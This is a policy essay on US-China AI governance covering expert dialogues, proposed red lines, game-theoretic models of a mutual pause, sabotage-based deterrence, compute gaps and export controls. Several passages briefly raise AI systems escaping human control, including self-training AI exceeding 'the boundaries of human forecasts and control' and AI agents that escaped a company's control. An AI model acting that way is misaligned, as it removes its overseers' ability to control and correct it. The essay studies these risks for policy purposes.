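The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, have held their own talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants are mainly security specialists and discuss armies more than AI laboratories. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that useful norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and then spread, and that he hoped norms on AI would do the same.

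Their best-known product is a glossary made up of parallel lists, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, though participants have sometimes called it shared. In February 2024 the teams compared their governments' published definitions of the first six terms but did not try to merge them, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A year later they proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong, who worked on the project, said at a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently", China Daily reported.

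The differences matter when negotiators set a threshold. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts call a risk catastrophic only if the event would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's people, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. A cyberattack that caused serious financial losses could cross the Beijing red line and still fall far short of that definition. If the new incident channel covered only catastrophes in the glossary's sense, neither government would have had to report any of the AI accidents of 2026.

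Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that many experts on both sides share similar worries whatever their politics. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of expert opinion in either country as a whole, because people who think AI risk is exaggerated are unlikely to take part in seven years of meetings about it.

In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for red lines, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sisson proposed that only people have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding alone to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protections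 for energy, finance and healthcare, and for a military hotline.

These lines restrict what commanders may delegate to a machine, so a government could obey all of them without slowing any developer. They are also easier to define than the Beijing lines, but violations would be no easier to prove. Jiang wanted the two sides to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different amount of autonomy. The American glossary already defines it by what a weapon's operator knows and decides, but after seven years of dialogue the two sides still had no common definition.

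### Did any of it reach the governments?

The best evidence that the dialogue influenced the two governments is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said in January 2025 that participants in the dialogue had agreed on human control over launch decisions before the two presidents endorsed it. He did not claim that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Washington had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so the American side did not need the idea. The dialogue may have been more useful in Beijing, where the Tsinghua team could discuss the idea with officials before Xi had to take a position.

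The 2026 talks may be a second case. In an essay written before Trump's trip to Beijing, Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line just before the September summit. Both governments then listed the line among the summit's results, and by November Bessent expected an exchange on testing. But the Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and many other people wanted it too. The line also came out of talks between economic officials, whereas Jiang had proposed a military one.

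The Chinese scientists have ties to the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading experts set up the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In July 2025, an official of the state planning body confirmed that the institute had government support. He also praised the Shanghai laboratory's principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability. That month Hinton met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, but the published accounts do not show which risks they discussed.

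A year later Xi made his first known public remarks about loss of control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The scientists may have contributed to this, but Xi had other sources. The academic Zheng Nanning, who had signed none of the IDAIS statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control". DigiChina also doubts that China's leaders use "loss of control" in exactly the same sense as safety researchers.

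The wording has tended to get weaker when put into practice. Wei Kai, one of the Shanghai signatories, directs the AI institute at the industry ministry's research academy. The academy runs voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies and helped update them within days of the Shanghai meeting. The 22 companies now promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the text doesn't define those risks and contains no red lines.

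Individual signatures have not bound companies either. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement and its chief scientist signed the one from Venice, yet by 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Bowman's employer, Anthropic, also uses its models for a growing share of its research. Both companies could answer that people still approve the work, and the Beijing line on self-improvement leaves unclear whether that is enough.

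### The Pugwash precedent

The Beijing signatories credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some participants soon gained influence. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960, and within weeks John F. Kennedy chose him as presidential science adviser.

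Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend meetings with their American colleagues, and they reported back afterward. Through them, the Americans could learn what Moscow would tolerate and get an argument heard there. The same is probably true of the Chinese participants today, particularly someone as well connected as Fu Ying. A Chinese signature is therefore fair evidence that Beijing permits an idea, though not that it will adopt it. American professors don't need permission, so their signatures are much weaker evidence of Washington's position.

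The lack of freedom matters more in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, recalls that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She believes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Friendships formed at conferences are unlikely to make officials talk sooner.

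The stronger objection to the comparison with Pugwash is that states owned the nuclear weapons it discussed, while private companies build frontier AI. Nobody who runs a leading American developer signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a member of the Brookings team, makes a more modest case for unofficial talks. He argues that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, and that experts can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown.

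The official AI talks of May 2024 cast some doubt on this argument. By then, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, partly to prepare the ground for such talks. Yet Ryan Hass, also of Brookings, calls the official meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He still thinks dialogue is worthwhile, because progress tends to come suddenly after long periods when nothing seems to happen.

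Pugwash had a similar experience with nuclear testing. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground tests, and that December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept some on Soviet soil. But the governments failed to agree on how many inspections each would allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. Violations of any of the Beijing red lines would be harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

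## When a promise to pause can be believed

The 1963 test ban did not depend on trust, because each superpower could detect a breach and had little to gain from a single secret test. To believe a promise to pause frontier AI, Washington and Beijing would each need similar grounds for thinking the other would lose by cheating. How much a state expects to gain by cheating depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks winning the AI race would be.

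### Two games

Game theorists have two standard models of this choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers to race whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The right-hand column below uses their example payoffs, and the middle column changes one number.

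| What happens | Value to the state in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to the state in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 | 10 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 12 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects its rival to pause gains 2 points by racing, so it will break a promise to pause if there is no penalty for doing so. In the stag hunt, it loses 8 points by racing against a paused rival. Two such states could keep an agreement without punishment if each were confident enough that the other would pause.

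Racing while the other side pauses is worth less to a state that might lose control of the AI it builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how large that risk must be to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The post assumes that a joint pause is worth zero and that losing control would be a disaster for both sides. The threshold is then the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of the disaster. A 10% risk is enough if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

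The post partly answers Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that a state has to race unless it puts the chance of doom well above 50%. The threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom is at most as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that the people deciding might value winning very highly, since superintelligence could perhaps save them from dying of old age. The author doubts that heads of government think this way, but the reader's point has some merit because Trump is 80 and Xi is 73.

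A joint pause becomes possible past the turning point, but it may still be unlikely. Suppose, as in the post, that losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and that a disaster is nine times as bad. A state that puts the risk of losing control at 11% is just past the turning point into a stag hunt, but it should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will too. If it puts the risk at 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. The author notes that fear of losing the race does not move the turning point. But it does raise the confidence a state needs. If losing is twice as bad, a state that puts the risk at 20% needs to be 55% sure instead of 44%.

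The two states may also see the danger differently. If Beijing feared losing control of AI and Washington did not, Washington would gain by racing ahead while China paused. Beijing could foresee this, so it would have little reason to pause. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and many Chinese policymakers think engineers can manage it, so on their stated views both governments are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt.

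### What the race models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cover both games with one formula. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach artificial general intelligence receives A, and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

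(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the average gain from accelerating against a careful rival. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, that gain is 16, so joint restraint becomes stable once the shared loss exceeds 16. Cooperation therefore gets easier if the danger grows, if safety work slows development only a little, or if coming second isn't so bad.

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a lead and uses surveys of AI researchers to set the chance of disaster from racing at 15%. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both race or both pause, and the loser gets nothing. With moderate technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that the leader would prefer to pause if its rival paused, however mild the disaster. If the leader paused, the trailing country would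 race unless it thought the disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

On these numbers, China, as the laggard, would be the harder state to hold to a pause. But this result depends on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, two pausing states still compete to build superintelligence but do so as safely as they can, so the leader usually wins. If a pause instead meant a fixed ceiling that let China catch up, China would have more reason to comply and the United States would have less.

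*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up for speed. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Suppose two teams each regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and differences in skill matter as much as differences in safety. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 80% with five such teams, and falls to zero with two teams that are half as hostile.

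The risk for the two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67% if each knows the other's skill, because a team that knows it is only just ahead cuts more corners. This matters for inspections, because confirming that China had stopped training would reassure Washington, but also reporting that China had nearly caught up might alarm it. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the reassuring kind of information because its teams can't make agreements.

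### The commitment problem

A deal can fail even when both states prefer it to the alternative. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his main answers is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the settlement and no higher authority can make it comply. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

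A pause would create the same difficulty even between sincere governments. Suppose both intend to keep it, but two years later researchers in one country find a way to reach superintelligence within months on the chips they already have. Their government would then have a far stronger reason to cheat than it had when it signed, and the other government would have foreseen this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable around superintelligence because "breakout" was too easy.

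In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sihao Huang, then a fellow at RAND, suggested that the United States credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, so that China would feel less need to race. But a state with superintelligence could break that promise, and perhaps nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over seemingly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. By that reasoning, the two states could divide the gains from superintelligence if they could trust the winner to keep sharing. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the same situation and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

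### How likely detection has to be

Two states can partly solve a commitment problem if each is likely enough to catch the other cheating. Let C be the value to a state of a pause that both sides keep, W the value of cheating successfully, and L the value of cheating when the rival finds out in time to respond. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth pL + (1 − p)W on average. The state complies if C is at least that much, which means that

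p ≥ (W − C) / (W − L)

If C is 60, W is 100 and L is 20, the threshold is 40 divided by 80, or 50%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the values for either government.

Now suppose the state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will cheat, which would leave the state with 10 if it complies. Complying is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, and the threshold rises to 55/80, or about 69%. This is slightly too high, because the rival's cheating would also make the state's own cheating less valuable. If W fell to 85 as a result, the threshold would be about 62%.

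Suspicion can therefore destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held. Two states that each had a 60% chance of catching the other cheating would comply if they trusted each other but cheat if they were suspicious.

Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. Suppose a successful cheat might lose control of what it built, and values that outcome at −300:

| Chance that a successful cheat loses control | W | Detection threshold if the state trusts its rival | Threshold if it sees a 30% chance of cheating |
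|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 69% |
| 5% | 80 | 33% | 58% |
| 10% | 60 | 0% | 38% |

At a 10% risk, a state gains nothing by cheating on a pause that its rival keeps, so a state that trusts its rival needs no policing. Any higher risk makes the choice a stag hunt, in which each state does best to keep the pause if it expects the other to do the same. A state that suspects its rival of cheating would still need to face a 38% chance of detection to keep the pause. Convincing both governments that the danger is real would therefore allow less demanding inspections, but inspections would still be necessary.

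Deterrence depends on how likely the potential cheat thinks detection is. If American spies could find any secret Chinese training run but Beijing didn't know it, their ability wouldn't deter Beijing. Detection must also come before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, or the cheating has succeeded. The threshold would also change as models improved, which affects whether to pause early or late.

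### The self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the Americans could finish. The United States could avoid an attack only if China misunderstood the stakes, didn't know how far the project had progressed, or expected to win the race. If China expected to win, the race would be too close for the United States to spend any time on safety.

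The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped, and an advantage that large probably requires progress too fast for safety researchers to keep up with. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer restraint, and that verification "could be far from perfect". On their example payoffs, a state should pause if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will. That figure depends on the payoffs they chose. If racing alone were worth 8 and a mutual race 5, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would need to be at least 71% confident that its rival would pause before pausing itself.

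They also describe a state that races despite the danger. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would have to more than halve the risk from China to change that decision.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more pessimistic model, in which fear of coming second makes players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a state is sure its rival will build anyway, it gains little by waiting, because it faces the catastrophe whoever causes it. An agreement would have to make each state less sure that its rival will build. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,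 and warn the United States against provoking it to do so.

Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race is worth less than its advocates suppose, and a rival has less reason to attack the country in the lead. But they add that a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

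*The Manhattan Trap* is most convincing as an argument against a national project to build superintelligence. It is weaker against a government that only wants better products and weapons, and Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological lead is a different policy. By late 2026, however, the two policies were hard to separate because companies used the same models and data centres to serve customers and to develop the next generation of models. This overlap also undermines the paper's claim that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

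### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to show restraint without promising to pause. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would keep developing AI in secret if nobody could verify the pause. In their view, states already deter each other because any of them can sabotage a rival's project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

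A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, move to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data centre would be a poor defence, since construction would take three to five times as long and insiders or hackers could still get in.

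Sabotage would serve as a punishment for cheating. If it reduced L from 20 to 0 in the first worked example, the detection threshold would fall from 50% to 40%, a useful but modest improvement. The saboteur would still have to find the project first. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability similarly depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. The precedents it cites include cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. North Korea built the bomb anyway, and neither country could retaliate against the United States on the scale that China could.

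Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotage risks military escalation. Better security might also make covert attacks impossible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Two of the proposal's recommendations also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but they also recommend cyberattacks that look like technical faults, because these cause little diplomatic damage. A government that blames a failed training run on a software bug learns nothing about the consequences of cheating. If it instead suspects sabotage whenever a run fails, it may retaliate for an attack that never happened, or for damage done by AI agents that escaped a company's control.

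It is also unclear which projects would justify an attack. Beijing could already call the next large American training run a bid for dominance, and Washington could say the same of a Chinese one. An agreed ceiling would give both sides a clearer test, which makes sabotage more plausible as a backstop to a pause than as a substitute for one. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They think the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that states would accept verification to reduce the risk to their own projects.

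### Signals that are costly to fake

A government that plans to cheat on a pause can make the same public promise as one that plans to comply. Katzke and Futerman consider such a promise a fairly weak commitment, because breaking it mainly damages a state's reputation, and no realistic penalty would outweigh a threat to the state's survival. A signal is better evidence of intent if it would burden a cheating government more than an honest one.

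Some expensive gestures fail this test. A government that withdrew its companies' best models from sale would sacrifice a lot of revenue, but a cheat would lose no more than an honest state and could go on using the models for research. Washington's June order against Anthropic would have been a poor signal for this reason. Better signals get in the way of cheating itself:

- A state could admit foreign inspectors to some of its data centres before the other side did the same. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in a joint experiment that Huang cites as a precedent.
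- It could move chips to a neutral country, or commit them to customers under long contracts with heavy penalties. A secret training run would need those chips.
- It could leave its largest data centres unfortified. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding on this, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A state planning a breakout would want the protection.
- It could pass a law that put evaluators inside its companies during training. A cheat would then have to deceive or remove its own officials.

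Huang also suggests linking AI to other issues, so that a state caught cheating would lose something elsewhere, such as a trade deal. This is more a way of lowering L than a signal of good intentions, and it works only if the other state would carry out the threat.

Even a perfect signal of a government's current intentions would not solve Fearon's commitment problem, because an honest government may later lose office or be tempted to break its promise. Signals that are slow to undo help more. A government could repudiate a speech in an afternoon, but it might need months to recover chips it had sent abroad. It could expel inspectors just as quickly, but the expulsion would at least warn the other side.

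## What each side would want in return

The United States has better models than China and far more compute, so the two countries would give up different amounts under the same limit. Beijing would want a deal that leaves it room to catch up, and Washington would want one that protects its lead. How hard it is to agree on terms depends on how large that lead is.

### The gap in models

Spring estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put China seven or eight months behind the United States. But the lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

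In July, China seemed to close the gap with the United States. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described developers as dazzled. But Kimi did much worse at exploiting security flaws. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the Kimi results fitted the UK AI Security Institute's earlier estimate that openly released models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. By November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought it could reach nine.

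Some of the disagreement is about method. Developers release models every few months, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equivalent. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in October and scores between an American model from January and one from April. The lag is nine months if the analyst compares it with the January model and six if they use the April one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. That figure could be consistent with a lag of several months, since a few points on a test may take months to gain.

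Six to nine months is a fair estimate of the gap between released American and Chinese models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the comparison could change if an agreement made both sides declare all their models.

### The gap in compute

One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has by one estimate about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, with a 90% range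 of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the difference between the countries. Wang puts total US compute at about seven times China's. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly by renting compute abroad. They had remote use of foreign compute equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian trade site ServerNews in October.

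Chinese production is much weaker. In 2026, Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the performance, for roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). This overstates the American advantage because Nvidia sells to the whole world. Still, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

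China has stayed within months of the American frontier with about a seventh of the compute, helped by efficient engineering and by distilling American models. An agreement that held the ratio of the two countries' compute constant would therefore not stop their relative capabilities from changing.

### Three limits that sound equal

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 15, close to the present ratio, and that each would double its compute every year without an agreement. The growth rate is only an illustration, but it makes the designs easy to compare.

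| Rule | United States after two years | China after two years | Ratio | Who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 400 | 60 | 6.7 to 1 | |
| Both freeze at present levels | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | China |
| Both accept a cap of 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 | The United States |
| Both halve their growth rate | 225 | 34 | 6.7 to 1 | China |

Both countries would stop building under a freeze, but China would stop at 15. It would have to halt Huawei's expansion, which Beijing treats as a national priority, and leave much of its electricity unused. Wang notes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States. Chips are the main thing holding China back, and a freeze would make that weakness permanent. Many Chinese observers already suspect that this is the purpose of American calls for a slowdown.

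A cap of 15 would require no cuts from China today. American companies would have to shut down 85 units that they have already paid for, and Washington would lose the lead that nearly everyone in American politics wants to keep. Negotiators could soften this by capping only training compute, so that the other 85 units could keep serving customers. But the United States could switch those chips back to training within days, so China might still be exposed despite having formal equality.

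Halving growth rates suits the United States best. The ratio between the two countries stays the same, while the absolute difference rises from 85 units to 191. If China had expected to grow faster than the United States from its smaller base, an equal percentage cut would also make it take longer to catch up.

In one possible compromise, the United States would stop at 100 and China could keep building until it reached the same level. China would reach 60 after two years and 100 during the third. Washington would dislike this, but a two-year pause would end with the United States still ahead, 100 to 60. The United States and Japan agreed to the same ratio for capital ships in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

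### The naval ratios of 1922

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted smaller shares. The signatories also agreed to build almost no new ships of these kinds for ten years.

Japan's delegates asked for tonnage equal to 70% of America's and settled for 60%. Their leader, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, believed Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Japan's navy was already taking close to a third of the national budget. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions, so the American negotiators knew Japan would accept 60% if the United States held firm.

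Japan also got something in return. The United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific to fight Japan without strong bases at the far end, and the United States also had to keep ships in the Atlantic. Even with 60% of the American tonnage, Japan could expect to be the stronger navy in its own waters. It also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted it to scrap. The concessions were not only Japan's, since the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty American ships.

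The limits held for nearly fifteen years. But they did not cap the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those. When a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too, many Japanese officers treated Japan's lower ratio as a national humiliation. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the next year. As the military gained power, Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal from the first treaty in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the weight that treaty had allowed.

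A great power will therefore sometimes accept second place, at least for a while, if it expects to fall further behind without a deal and gets something valuable in exchange. It is hard to find an AI equivalent of the unfortified bases. Distance made a smaller fleet good enough for defence, but it doesn't protect a power grid from a better hacking model on another continent. Beijing could not be confident that 15 units, or even 60, would be enough to defend China. Limits on compute would also leave both countries free to compete in algorithms, as the navies did in cruisers. Two years' notice is a long warning for shipbuilders, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

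At least one person in Beijing has drawn a more pessimistic lesson from arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall describes telling a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after 1962. The counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

### Export controls as something to trade

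Washington's obvious concession would be to relax export controls. Beall says everyone he met in China in May complained about the same American policies in the same order: export controls, limits on remote computing, then the blacklisting of companies. He argues that this pressure gives the United States the leverage it lacked at the Geneva talks in 2024. But Washington had restricted chip sales since 2022, so it already had plenty of leverage in Geneva and still gained nothing.

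Beall would not trade away the controls. He wants a "competition floor", below which the two countries would cooperate on AI weapons and runaway AI, and above which they would compete without restraint and controls would be tighter. A pause would slow that competition.

The leverage the controls provide depends on what Beijing wants to buy. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Chinese demand was weak. The internet regulator had already told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) concluded that China did not want what it was getting. *AI Hardware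 Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported that buyers were still avoiding American chips in September 2026, even where they could get licences. DeepSeek was reportedly planning to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre.

Chinese developers would gladly use the best American hardware. It is Beijing that would rather have a domestic chip industry, partly because a country that relies on American chips gives Washington a way to punish it later. This counts against the argument of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, that selling to China keeps it dependent. The possible concessions differ a good deal:

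| What Washington could offer | Value to Beijing | Could Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | Low, while Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese | Only by refusing further sales |
| Rented computing in third countries | High for developers now, lower as Huawei improves | Yes, almost at once |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | Very high | Partly, by stopping parts and servicing |

Somala and Bye doubt that China will produce the most advanced chipmaking machines itself before 2030, so access to them is the concession most likely to change Beijing's mind. It is also the concession Washington would least like to make, because China would keep the machines after a pause ended. The Dutch company that makes them would also need its own government's permission to sell them. Rented computing is a more realistic offer. Washington could allow it while China kept to a limit and cut it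 off after a breach, though Beijing would see the danger of relying on it.

In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Its new rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips often end up in China, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign chip factories. On November 23 the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, and six others. Meanwhile, American AI companies were trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Parekh observed in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) that smuggling, renting and distillation all became harder in the same month.

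Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although it was formally a Commerce Department measure. Because Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, he is well placed to trade relief from the rule for a limit on development. But the Americans have excluded export controls from those talks, and neither government has said that he offered such a trade.

Some Americans want to use export controls instead of an agreement. As Rhodium Group describes their case, AI that can build its own successors may be dangerous enough to justify speed limits, but the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Tighter controls would slow China without its consent. This might give the United States some time, and it wouldn't require inspections inside China. But China would have made no commitment to limit its own AI development. Its developers would keep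 training the best models they could, with more reason to hurry and less reason to tell anyone about an accident.

### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the claim that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The threat could be limited to chips and rented computing or extend to ordinary trade. Either way, their conclusion depends on several other assumptions.

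Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on China caring about second place as much as they believe it does. Its leaders' ambitions and the reaction to Amodei's proposal suggest that it does. But China may object less to being second temporarily than permanently. Japan accepted an inferior naval ratio for more than a decade, and China might not see a two-year pause that let it keep building as second place at all.

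Throttling also has to leave China worse off than the deal would. Rhodium Group's projections give a rough test. In one scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent computing through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on how well China's own chip production goes:

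| American policy | Chinese chip production | US lead in compute, 2030 | China's compute if the US has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Strong | 3 times | 33 |
| Permissive | Weak | 5 times | 20 |
| Strict | Strong | 5 times | 20 |
| Strict | Weak | 17 times | 6 |

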